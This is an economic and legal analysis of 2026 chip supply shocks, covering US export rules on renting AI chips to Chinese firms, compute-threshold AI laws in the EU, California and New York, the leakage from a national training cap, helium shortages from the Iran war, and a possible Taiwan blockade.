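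Much of what happened next is known only from unnamed sources. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, the Financial Times reported on 19 November, citing several people briefed on the matter, that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers, including makers of consumer electronics, that they would pause some deliveries while they applied for US licences. Reuters also reported that TSMC had ordered a stop to affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below, according to 박 (2026) in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* describes a Nikkei Asia report whose source said that TSMC had also held back shipments to designers outside China while it checked whether they complied.

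Soha's *Mỹ áp quy định xuất khẩu mới* quotes TSMC as saying, in response to the reports, that it does not comment on its communications with customers, knows about the new requirements and will comply with them. Samsung did not reply. Nobody has confirmed how many chips the two companies held back. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu. The reports did not establish that either manufacturer had stopped deliveries to any of these customers.

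The pause is easy to believe because the rule gives both manufacturers a strong reason for it. A company that ships a presumed data-centre chip without a licence risks penalties and the loss of its access to American machines, but loses relatively little from a few weeks' delay. The claim that non-Chinese designers also had to wait is plausible for the same reason, but fewer sources support it.

An industry insider told the Financial Times that Washington would probably approve licences for phone chips, but that the process could still delay production considerably. When a chip is designed for one company's phone, that company cannot buy a replacement on the open market, and TSMC cannot sell finished stock to anyone else. TSMC would lose less from cancelled future orders than from unsold stock, because its most advanced lines were fully booked earlier in 2026 and other customers would probably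 take the capacity.

Shares in Malaysian data-centre companies fell after the announcement and shares in Chinese chipmakers rose, because investors expected business to move from one to the other. But SMIC and Huawei would struggle to meet extra demand soon because of poor yields and the shortage of HBM. Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips would have more reason to buy Nvidia's H200, though their ability to do so depends on Beijing letting in the stock it has kept waiting in Hong Kong.

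Nvidia is at less risk. In the simple market model, other customers would buy the chips that Malaysian operators can no longer import, because chips are scarce. The operators, however, cannot move a building and its power connection to another country. Demand for data centres is strong, so many could replace their Chinese tenants, but an operator that built a site for one large Chinese customer may have trouble finding another customer who wants that location.

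Beijing threatened countermeasures against the rule, but five days after it took effect, China extended its pause on the minerals ban. The truce with Washington therefore held at first, though China could still retaliate later.

### Does BIS have authority over computing services?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer in Kuala Lumpur is a service, and BIS had told companies for years that such services fell outside its rules.

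BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict remote access to AI chips through cloud services. The bill has had bipartisan support but has not become law. WilmerHale treats BIS's support as a sign that the agency thought it needed a change in the statute, and concludes that BIS's authority for every part of the rule is unclear.

In BIS's defence, the rule requires a licence for a chip based on what the buyer will do with it, as export controls have long done, rather than banning a service directly. BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls". Wiley accepts that the rule does not, on its face, entirely overturn the old position on cloud computing, though it narrows that position significantly.

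This defence is stronger for new shipments than for chips already in place. Shipping new processors to a data centre that will serve Chinese customers is an export, and BIS's power to attach conditions to it is hard to dispute. If the chips are already in place and the operator takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an "in-country transfer". To uphold this, a court would have to accept that a new customer amounts to a transfer of the hardware, even though the chips have not moved and the operator still owns them.

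The case is weakest for a data centre that continues to serve the same Chinese customers after February 2027, because nothing has been exported and no use has changed. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift. BIS's stated sanction is to cut off future chips, which it may be able to do even if the continuing service is legal.

#### A claim about the past

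BIS also reinterpreted its October 2023 rule. It now maintains that sending chips "for an entity" headquartered in China always included shipments to a foreign data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

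The reinterpreted control and the new one catch different arrangements. Suppose that a single Chinese company rents H100s from a data centre outside China:

| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented by the Chinese company | October 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | November 2026 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Applies | Applies |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | Does not apply | Applies |
| 1,000 | 700 | Applies | Does not apply |
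| 10,000 | 500 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A small data centre that stays below the new limit can therefore still breach the old control. An operator that relied on BIS's published advice about cloud computing could reasonably object that it had no warning. BIS could answer that its advice covered the service, not the earlier export of the chips. The operators most at risk are those that built sites mainly for one Chinese customer, and they must now choose between reporting themselves and hoping that BIS does not investigate.

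A court may not settle these questions soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from much of the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so the questions would most likely reach court when a company defends itself against a penalty. Few large data-centre operators would want to be in that position while they still need American chips. Congress could end most of the dispute over future conduct by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

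### Can the United States enforce the rule abroad?

BIS has few staff abroad and cannot inspect a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's agreement. Its main power is over future supply. An operator that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips has to show its supplier who its customers are, and if it refuses, the supplier has to stop selling to it. This puts strong pressure on operators that are expanding, but an operator content with the chips it has is under less pressure and could keep serving Chinese customers for the years that those chips remain useful.

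Evasion would probably go through intermediaries. A Chinese company could rent through several unrelated foreign firms that each stay below the limit. The operator knows who pays the bill, but it may not know who uses a model that its customer trained. The supplier has less direct information, since it relies mainly on documents from the data centre, and both companies earn money if the sale goes ahead.

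Host governments could check more easily. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Power use would help reveal chips that had been moved elsewhere, since a data centre that claims 10,000 GPUs should use enough electricity to run them. It would not show who was renting the chips. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export rules. Malaysia and Singapore depend heavily on trade with the United States, but they also trade heavily with China, which could put pressure on them if they cooperate with Washington.

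Companies may face the same conflict. Wingtech has sued Nexperia under China's law against foreign sanctions, and a data-centre operator with assets in China could face a similar claim if it ended a contract because of the US rule.

The controls on chip factories are much easier to enforce. TSMC and Samsung make nearly all the advanced chips that Chinese designers order abroad, both depend on American machines and software, and both reportedly stopped shipments within days. BIS needs the cooperation of only these two companies to enforce the factory controls, but the rental rule requires the cooperation of hundreds of data-centre operators and their customers. By Farrell and Newman's test, the United States has effective authority over a hub in chip manufacturing, but cloud computing has no comparable hub outside the large American companies.

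The rule also does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because it restricts only exports and transfers in foreign countries, as National Law Review points out. American officials can monitor data centres in the United States more closely than foreign ones, but they would need another legal basis to stop the rentals.

### The evidence by early December

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for about two weeks, and existing data centres did not need licences until February, so any estimate of its effect is a projection. If rented chips supplied 30% of China's advanced compute and Chinese companies could not replace any of them, the rule would cut that compute by 30%. If they could replace half, with domestic chips, smaller rentals or licensed ones, the cut would be 15%. The share of rentals that BIS licenses could affect the size of the cut more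 than anything Chinese companies do. The checks on factories seem to have had an effect already, if the reports about TSMC and Samsung are right.

The rule was aimed at Chinese AI developers, but almost at once phone makers, Israeli chip designers and South-East Asian data-centre operators also had to deal with it, and American suppliers have to investigate their customers' customers. Quick approval of licences for phone chips would remove some of these side effects. The rest, such as the advantage for American cloud companies in Malaysia, come from the design of the rule.

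BIS had not changed the rule by early December. The rule is interim, and companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027, so BIS may well amend the details even without a shock. BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule after about four months, amid protests. The new rule is narrower and has no worldwide licence requirement based on destination, so it may have fewer opponents. But it will be tested early, because the truce with China expires on 10 January, before the first data centres need their licences.

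## Limits on training compute set by one jurisdiction

BIS wrote the rental rule, like the earlier chip controls, to keep computing power from a foreign rival. Governments can also regulate developers who work or sell at home. Under the laws in force, a developer that uses more than a set number of operations to train a model must give the authorities information and do safety work, but it may still train the model. Some researchers want governments to stop training runs above a limit, and a country that did so alone would face much more leakage.

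### Laws triggered by training compute

The European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is the lowest. Under *Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a developer whose model exceeds it must manage risks, report incidents, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue in its notification that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the threshold was crossed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties.

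The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

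New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same two cut-offs. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* adds a registration requirement for the larger developers, who also pay for the office that supervises them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

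| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Revenue line for extra duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Foreign developers | Covered if they put the model on the EU market | Definition does not mention location | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating partly in New York |
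| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A company that trains a model in Texas and sells it in France has the same duties as one in Paris, and it must also appoint a representative in the EU before selling there. The European Commission also counts some internal uses as putting a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. Moving training abroad does not free a developer from these duties unless it also gives up its European customers. Because these laws give developers little reason to relocate, they are poor evidence of how many would move to escape a ban.

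### What 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost

Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, which at 16 bits per number equals 2,250 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that peak, the rate assumed earlier for the rental limit, it performs 900 trillion. The chip-time needed to reach the EU threshold is:

10<sup>25</sup> / (9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 1.11 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or about 3.1 million chip-hours

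A cluster of 1,000 chips would take about 129 days. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per B200, this would cost $12.3 million.

| | Operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 million | $12.3 million |
| Rental price doubles | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 million | $24.7 million |
| Chips do twice the work at the same price | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.5 million | $6.2 million |
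| Both changes | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.5 million | $12.3 million |

The legal trigger is the same in every row. A developer can also get the third row's saving from an existing chip by using 8-bit numbers, because the three definitions count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. BIS's TPP measure instead multiplies by bit length.

National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the text Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined covered developers by what they spent on compute. Legislators had already agreed to replace that test with the revenue line. If a law covered anyone who spent $20 million on a training run, the run in the first row would be exempt. If a shortage then doubled rental prices, the same run would be covered, though the model would be no more dangerous.

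Prices can still affect the European rule when the Commission itself designates a model, because the criteria in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act allow it to infer training compute from estimated cost, time or energy. If rental prices had doubled in the past year, an official who divided a developer's bill by the previous year's price would get twice the true amount of compute.

### Who crosses the threshold

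The number of developers who cross the threshold depends on the market. Suppose five developers have training budgets of $8 million, $10 million, $15 million, $20 million and $50 million. At the starting price, three can afford 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If rental prices double, only one can. If chips instead become twice as efficient, all five can. The largest developers can afford many times the threshold amount of compute, so a shortage mainly changes how many smaller developers the law covers.

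A shortage may also lead companies to adapt other developers' models instead of training their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Over the longer term, cheaper computing should bring more developers under these laws. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of July 2026, the Commission must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup>.

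Better algorithms can also make a threshold too high, because developers then need fewer operations to build an equally capable model. Chip shortages give developers a reason to look for such algorithms. A supply shock can therefore weaken a threshold over several years without changing the legal trigger.

### How a national cap would leak

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set size. Chips would carry tamper-proof limits on the number of operations, and governments would register chips, license their use and limit production. An expert panel would lower the training limit as algorithms improved, using tests of what models can do with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the system depends on international cooperation and on hardware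 that is not yet ready.

If a single government limited training compute, the effect on the chip market would depend on what developers did with the chips they had planned to use. A company that could not do one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could do several smaller ones, or use the same chips to answer users' questions, and then no chips would move abroad. The leakage formula from the market model applies only to chips that developers stop buying or renting.

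Estimates of the US share of world compute vary. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, puts it at 54%, but that figure covers all large cloud data centres, not only AI chips. The Institute for Progress puts the US share of AI compute at about three-quarters. The EU's share is harder to estimate, so the table uses assumed shares of 5% and 15%. The table shows the percentage of the home cut that extra use elsewhere would offset.

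| Supply and demand elasticities | US, 75% of world compute | US, 54% | EU, 15% | EU, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply (ε = 0, any η above 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Short run (ε = 0.2, η = 0.3) | 27% | 41% | 56% | 59% |
| Several years (ε = 1, η = 1) | 20% | 32% | 46% | 49% |
| Very responsive supply (ε = 2, η = 1) | 11% | 19% | 30% | 32% |

The acting country's size matters a lot if producers can cut output, but makes no difference if supply is fixed. As a rough illustration, if the US holds 75% of world compute and cuts its use by a fifth, or 15% of the world total, world use falls by about 12% at 20% leakage. If the EU holds 5% and makes the same proportional cut, world use falls by only about half of 1%.

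The buyers of the freed chips would also depend on which jurisdiction set the cap. If demand responded equally everywhere, the US, with 75% of world compute, would take about four-fifths of the chips that left a European market with 5% (0.75 / 0.95). A European cap meant to slow AI development would then mostly shift chips to American developers. Export controls would keep many of the chips freed by an American cap out of China, so buyers in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia would take most of them.

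Chip supply was close to fixed in 2026, so a cap in one country would have freed chips for buyers abroad. Some of those chips would probably have sat idle for a while, because buyers need a building and electricity before they can use them. A cap would move less computing abroad in a glut, because factories would respond to lower demand by making fewer chips.

### Relocating the training itself

Developers could also move their training to another country. A run at the US states' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 10,000 B200s about four months, and a company might be able to rent that many in an existing data centre abroad. The largest runs would need new sites, which take time to build. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays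 and cancellations, in 12%. The share was 30% in Malaysia and 25% in both France and the Netherlands. The overall figure may be too low, since not every delay is reported.

How easily a developer could escape a cap by moving depends on what the cap applies to. If it covered data centres on the country's territory, the developer could train abroad. If it covered the country's own companies wherever they trained, foreign companies could rent the domestic capacity those companies gave up. A government would need both rules, and probably also a ban on selling models that broke the limit, similar to the European duties that already apply to sales.

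### Can a government use its cloud companies abroad?

The United States could try to limit leakage by applying a cap to data centres that American companies operate abroad. International law recognises a state's claim to regulate its nationals, including companies, when they act in other countries. Cloud companies could keep records of large training runs and refuse to host any that exceed the cap.

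The review by Richardson and colleagues gives an idea of how far this would go. They searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked the sources by hand, and found projects in 123. These represented $360 billion of existing and planned investment as of the third quarter of 2024. The researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power because few projects publish their number of chips.

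| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Country where the data centre stands | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Any other country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

They then added the American share abroad to the 54% of world compute located in the United States:

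0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

With the AI figure of 56%, the result is 80%. If an American cap covered 76% of world compute instead of 54%, the formula implies that leakage would fall from 41% to 26% in the short run and from 32% to 19% after several years. With fixed supply, leakage would still be 100%.

The 76% measures what the United States might claim, and it is uncertain in both directions. More than a third of the investment has no known operator, and if American companies ran all of that portion, the figure would be about 93%. But the researchers had little data on China, whose data centres are less likely to have American operators, so 76% may be too high. Their list of operators also includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power and may not know what its tenants compute.

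Legal claims are harder to turn into control. The American and Chinese laws that the researchers cite oblige companies to hand over data stored abroad, a much smaller demand than refusing a customer's training run. The researchers expect that Washington would have to negotiate with the host countries. A host government could order an American company to keep serving its customers, leaving the company with conflicting orders, as happened to Nexperia. Over time, customers could also move to operators from other countries. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa already have more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

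Washington would still have its chip controls as a second means of pressure, since every AI project whose GPUs the researchers could identify used American designs. Operators could therefore reduce the leakage from an American cap, but how much depends on how far other governments cooperate.

The EU has no comparable option. Operators from outside the United States, China and the host country, a group that includes European cloud companies working abroad, accounted for 12% of projects but almost none of the investment. The EU could enforce a cap in any data centre on its own territory, but it would need American companies to apply European rules elsewhere. Chatham House argues that controls across the industry last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them, because American and Chinese companies run most AI infrastructure.

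### Would a cap give the lead to others?

Many politicians worry less that leakage would stop a cap from slowing AI development worldwide than that their own country would fall behind. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that this fear is not a good reason to drop safety rules, because technological leads in AI do not last long enough to justify the risk. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that well-designed rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and draws on research into environmental regulation, where most studies find small effects on competitiveness.

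Abiri's argument works well for duties such as testing and incident reports, which don't restrict what a developer can train, but much less well for a cap on training compute. If leads disappear in months, a country that stops training large models could lose its lead that quickly. At the pace Abiri cites, the remaining 2-point gap would have closed in less than four months, even with American developers still working at full speed. The figures are from a 2025 report, so they are weak evidence of the gap in late 2026.

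Whether followers would overtake a leader that paused depends on how they catch up. If they mostly copy published methods and learn from the leader's models, the pause would slow them too. If they mostly rely on their own research and chips, they would continue and overtake. Followers probably do both, and the gap figures cannot show how much each contributes.

American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones, and they would keep that advantage through a short pause because they could return their chips to large training runs when it ended. If a long cap led them to cancel chip orders, they would lose the advantage and their rivals would pay lower prices. In the market model, if American buyers cut their use by an amount equal to 10% of world use, chip prices would fall by about 7% after several years (assuming 54% of world compute is in the United States and supply and demand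 elasticities are both 1).

### Thresholds and caps compared

The memory shortage of 2026 did not change any of the thresholds. It may have kept some smaller developers below them, but the companies that most worried lawmakers could afford to cross them anyway. A cap on training compute would work worst during such a shortage, because the same waiting buyers who make a ban on chip exports easier to maintain would take whatever chips the country gave up.

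The developers the laws target, including foreign ones, bear most of the cost of the thresholds, and the $500 million cutoff exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties in California and New York. A developer that sells in all these places must meet several deadlines for the same incident. Under a national cap, the home country's developers and cloud companies would bear the cost, while foreign developers would get cheaper chips.

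The EU kept its threshold when it amended the AI Act in 2026. New York rewrote its law before it took effect, but for domestic reasons. Governor Hochul thought the original too vague, and the new version follows California's more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state laws are more exposed to federal action than to changes in the chip market. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium did not become law, but Congress could try again.

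## Earthquakes, helium and a Taiwan blockade

Government decisions about chips or minerals caused most of the earlier shocks, and AI demand caused the memory shortage. Earthquakes and wars can also stop chip production. The industry has come through several since 2022 without losing much output, mainly because it held stocks and could buy from other suppliers, but these would not help for long in a blockade of Taiwan.

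### Neon in 2022 and the earthquake of April 2024

DUV lithography machines print patterns with lasers that run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped producing neon. Reuters estimated that they had supplied 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon. Prices soared, but no large chipmaker reported closing a factory, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, counted record world chip sales of about $574 billion that year. Chipmakers used up stocks, recycled gas and bought more from China. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* notes that the shortage also led South Korea to seek other suppliers and produce such gases at home.

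On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.4 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, struck the island's east coast. TSMC, most of whose factories are on the west coast, evacuated some of them and scrapped some half-finished wafers. It had more than 70% of its machines running again within 10 hours and found no damage to its EUV machines. The company put its loss at about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance, or 0.4% of that quarter's revenue, and expected to make up most of the lost production before the quarter ended. Its power supply and buildings survived, so its quick recovery is a poor guide to the effects of a strong earthquake closer to its main factories. The 2011 earthquake in Japan, by contrast, reduced sales at firms several supply-chain links away from those in the disaster area.

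### How the war in Iran cut off Qatar's helium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, and the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, closed to most commercial shipping. Qatar exports nearly all its helium through the strait. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* cites US Geological Survey figures that Qatar produced 63 million of the world's roughly 190 million cubic metres in 2025. The United States produced 81 million. All other producers together made about 41 million, according to the agency's country figures in Mexico Business News' *War in Iran Cuts Global Helium Supply, Hits Chip Production*. Nearly half of that came from Russia, whose helium is under EU sanctions.

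At the start of March, Iranian strikes also forced Qatar to stop production at Ras Laffan, the gas complex where it makes its helium. Qatar said that month that the damage would cut its yearly helium exports by 14% and could take up to five years to repair, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. The cut amounts to about 9 million cubic metres a year, less than 5% of world output, so most of the missing helium could return once ships can sail and the plant restarts. But the restart may be slow. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports a Qatari estimate that the whole complex will take at least three years to return to full operation. About 30% of world supply was still unavailable in early November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

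Helium conducts heat well and does not react with other substances, so chipmakers use it to control wafer temperature during etching. Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium* calls this its most critical use in chipmaking. Chipmakers also use helium to cool EUV machines, to carry reactive chemicals during thin-film deposition, and to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its atoms pass through holes too small for other gases. Neon could replace it in some uses, but a Penn State physicist told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much. Data centres also depend on helium because most hard drives of 10 terabytes or more contain it.

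The spot price of helium had tripled by October. In the formula used earlier for memory prices, a loss of one-third of supply triples the price if the elasticities of supply and demand add up to about 0.37, close to the low values assumed for memory chips. But most users buy helium under long contracts, not on the spot market. If half the market had firm contracts, the elasticities would have to add up to 1 to give the same tripling.

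The contracts gave less protection than the simple model assumes. Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer in March it would deliver no more than half the usual amount and add a surcharge to the contract price. It declared force majeure, a clause that excuses a supplier from its obligations after an event outside its control.

### How long the stocks could last

South Korean manufacturers bought 64.7% of their helium from Qatar in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *Iran tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks*. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports, which include helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

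A supplier to Samsung told Reuters in March that Samsung and SK hynix held enough helium for four to six months (reported in Deccan Herald's *Helium Crisis Fear?*). These stocks last longer if some deliveries continue. A factory that loses 64.7% of its supply and makes up the shortfall from a four-month stock can run for 4 / 0.647, or about six months. A six-month stock lasts about nine. On that basis, the two companies could have kept running until sometime between September and December without finding new suppliers.

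Taiwan had a smaller buffer. In *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, Kara (2026) estimates that East Asian chip factories hold safety stocks of 60 to 90 days, and wrote in June that these were almost gone. With 88% of supply missing, stocks of that size would have run out between early May and mid-June. Companies cannot build very large reserves because liquid helium slowly boils off, and containers stranded by the closure had to vent gas. A Korean industry official said recycling can meet only about 20% of demand.

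Kara expected chipmakers to ration helium during the summer and favour their most profitable AI products. Hutcheson (2026) had predicted in March, in *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect*, that the shortage would most likely have very little effect on chip sales, because the industry's buyers had solved such problems quickly before.

### Did chip output fall?

Hutcheson's forecast has held up better. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reports that, at the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad helium-related disruption. A chemistry professor told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any plant closing. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts TSMC's third-quarter revenue in 2026 at $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier and above its own forecast.

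Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it also rises with prices, and no one can observe how much TSMC would have produced with plentiful helium. Some companies in the chip supply chain said in March that the war was beginning to affect production. Small manufacturers may have had more trouble than TSMC. Polar Semiconductor of Minnesota, for example, buys from three helium suppliers and said one of them had restricted its deliveries.

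Chipmakers kept running partly because they found new suppliers before their stocks ran out. The US share of Taiwan's purchases of helium and similar gases rose from under 4% in 2025 to almost 60% in the first half of 2026, according to UDN's *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單*. US helium exports rose by 70% after the war began. Chip factories normally test a new supplier's gas for months before accepting it, so they needed stocks in the meantime, though these were never meant to cover a closure this long.

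Chipmakers could also outbid other users. A factory that cannot replace helium will pay almost any price for it, because the gas is a tiny part of what a wafer costs. Suppose chipmakers normally use 25 of every 100 units of the world's helium, and world supply falls by a third. If chipmakers keep buying 25 units, everyone else has to manage with 42 units instead of 75, a cut of 44%. Some of them can use less, for instance by recycling the helium in MRI scanners or putting less of it in balloons. Chip factories' low elasticity makes production fragile, but it matters much less when a shortage hits a market with many other buyers who are more flexible.

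American supply may not be able to fill the gap indefinitely. CBS News reports that some suppliers are drawing on reserves in underground salt caverns and that most US helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming. Taiwan now depends heavily on the United States for helium instead of Qatar, which gives Washington a second source of leverage over factories it already controls through machines and software.

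### Taiwan's electricity

The war threatened Taiwan's electricity as well. Gas-fired stations produced nearly 48% of the island's power in 2025, and about a third of its liquefied natural gas came from Qatar, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan’s energy resilience*. Qatari gas therefore provided about 16% of Taiwan's electricity. TSMC alone uses almost 10% of the island's electricity. Taiwan stored only 11 days' worth of gas, much less than South Korea or Japan.

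Taiwan bought replacement gas from Australia, the United States and other countries. Its state energy company, CPC, also signed a contract for 1.2 million tonnes of American LNG a year (The Straits Times, *Taiwan says it has assurances over LNG supplies from ‘major’ country*). Taiwan could also burn more coal. In April TSMC said that the authorities had secured enough LNG to last until at least May. It expected higher prices for some gases and chemicals but no interruption in the near term (Avcıoğlu (2026), in *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro*). In June a deal to reopen the strait seemed close, and CPC hoped for Qatari cargoes by September (Liu (2026), in *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). Instead, the conflict spread to the Red Sea. Taiwan's energy supply was still stable in late July, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan accelerates winter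 energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*.

That month Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that cutting off Taiwan's energy could devastate the world economy. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that the economy ministry dismissed his concerns. The ministry's record in 2026 supports its position for a disruption in the Gulf, but Gelsinger's warning applies better to a disruption around Taiwan itself, where other exporters could not simply send more ships.

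### A blockade of Taiwan

Taiwan has about 18% of the world's capacity to make chips of all kinds, but a far larger share of the capacity to make the most advanced ones. TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Miller in *Usines de puces électroniques*. Taiwan's share is a little lower because TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona. Advanced chips also matter more to TSMC than they used to, and processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

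If no gas arrived, Taiwan's storage would last 11 days at normal use, or about three weeks if it halved consumption. The government could give chip factories priority and run its coal stations for as long as their fuel lasted. But almost all the fuel is imported, and so are the silicon wafers, photoresist and spare parts. If a blockade stopped ships but let aircraft through, TSMC could still export the processors it had already made, because they are light enough to send by air, but air freight would help it much less in making more.

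In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan involving the United States would cost the world economy about $10 trillion, or 10% of its output. The estimate assumes that Taiwan stops supplying chips, trade between China and the American side collapses, and financial markets fall sharply. The same study estimated that a blockade without a war would cost about 5% of world output. Other estimates for a blockade are lower. The Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or any military response. In 2023 the Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian think tank, put the first-year loss at $2.7 trillion. The estimates differ mainly in how far they assume the conflict would spread into trade and finance.

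All three predate most of the spending on AI data centres. TSMC's quarterly revenue was about $19 billion at the start of 2024 and has since more than doubled. Based on its results and forecasts, its revenue should be about $175 billion in 2026. Bloomberg's figure is nearly 60 times as large because it counts the products that cannot be finished without the chips and all the trade that a war would stop. Older chips add a lot to this loss. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* notes that Taiwan also makes large numbers of them for cars, industrial equipment and weapons.

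### How much of the US lead would remain

Washington uses its chip controls to keep American developers well ahead of Chinese ones in compute. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would cut off most of the new processors that Americans receive, while SMIC could in principle keep making Huawei's.

As a rough calculation, if the world's installed AI compute is 100 on the day Taiwanese production stops, the United States holds about 75, by the Institute for Progress's estimate. China holds about 15, based on a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also estimated that the total grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a normal year would add 230, of which American users might receive 170. The Institute for Progress expected the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026 if China had no access to American chips. That implies a gain of between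 3.5 and 8 for China, and the table uses 5.

| After one year | US compute | Chinese compute | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the shock | 75 | 15 | 5 times |
| No shock | 245 | 20 | 12 times |
| US receives no new chips | 75 | 20 | 3.8 times |
| US receives 10% of its normal supply | 92 | 20 | 4.6 times |
| US receives 25% of its normal supply | 118 | 20 | 5.9 times |
| US receives none, Chinese output halves | 75 | 17.5 | 4.3 times |

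American developers would need about 15% of their usual chip supply to keep their five-to-one lead over China. Samsung and Intel could make some of those chips, but only after a year or more of redesign. Most of the packaging lines are in Taiwan too. If the United States received no chips for several years and China doubled its output every year, China would overtake it in the fourth year. Assuming no supply for that long is pessimistic, since four years is long enough to build factories elsewhere.

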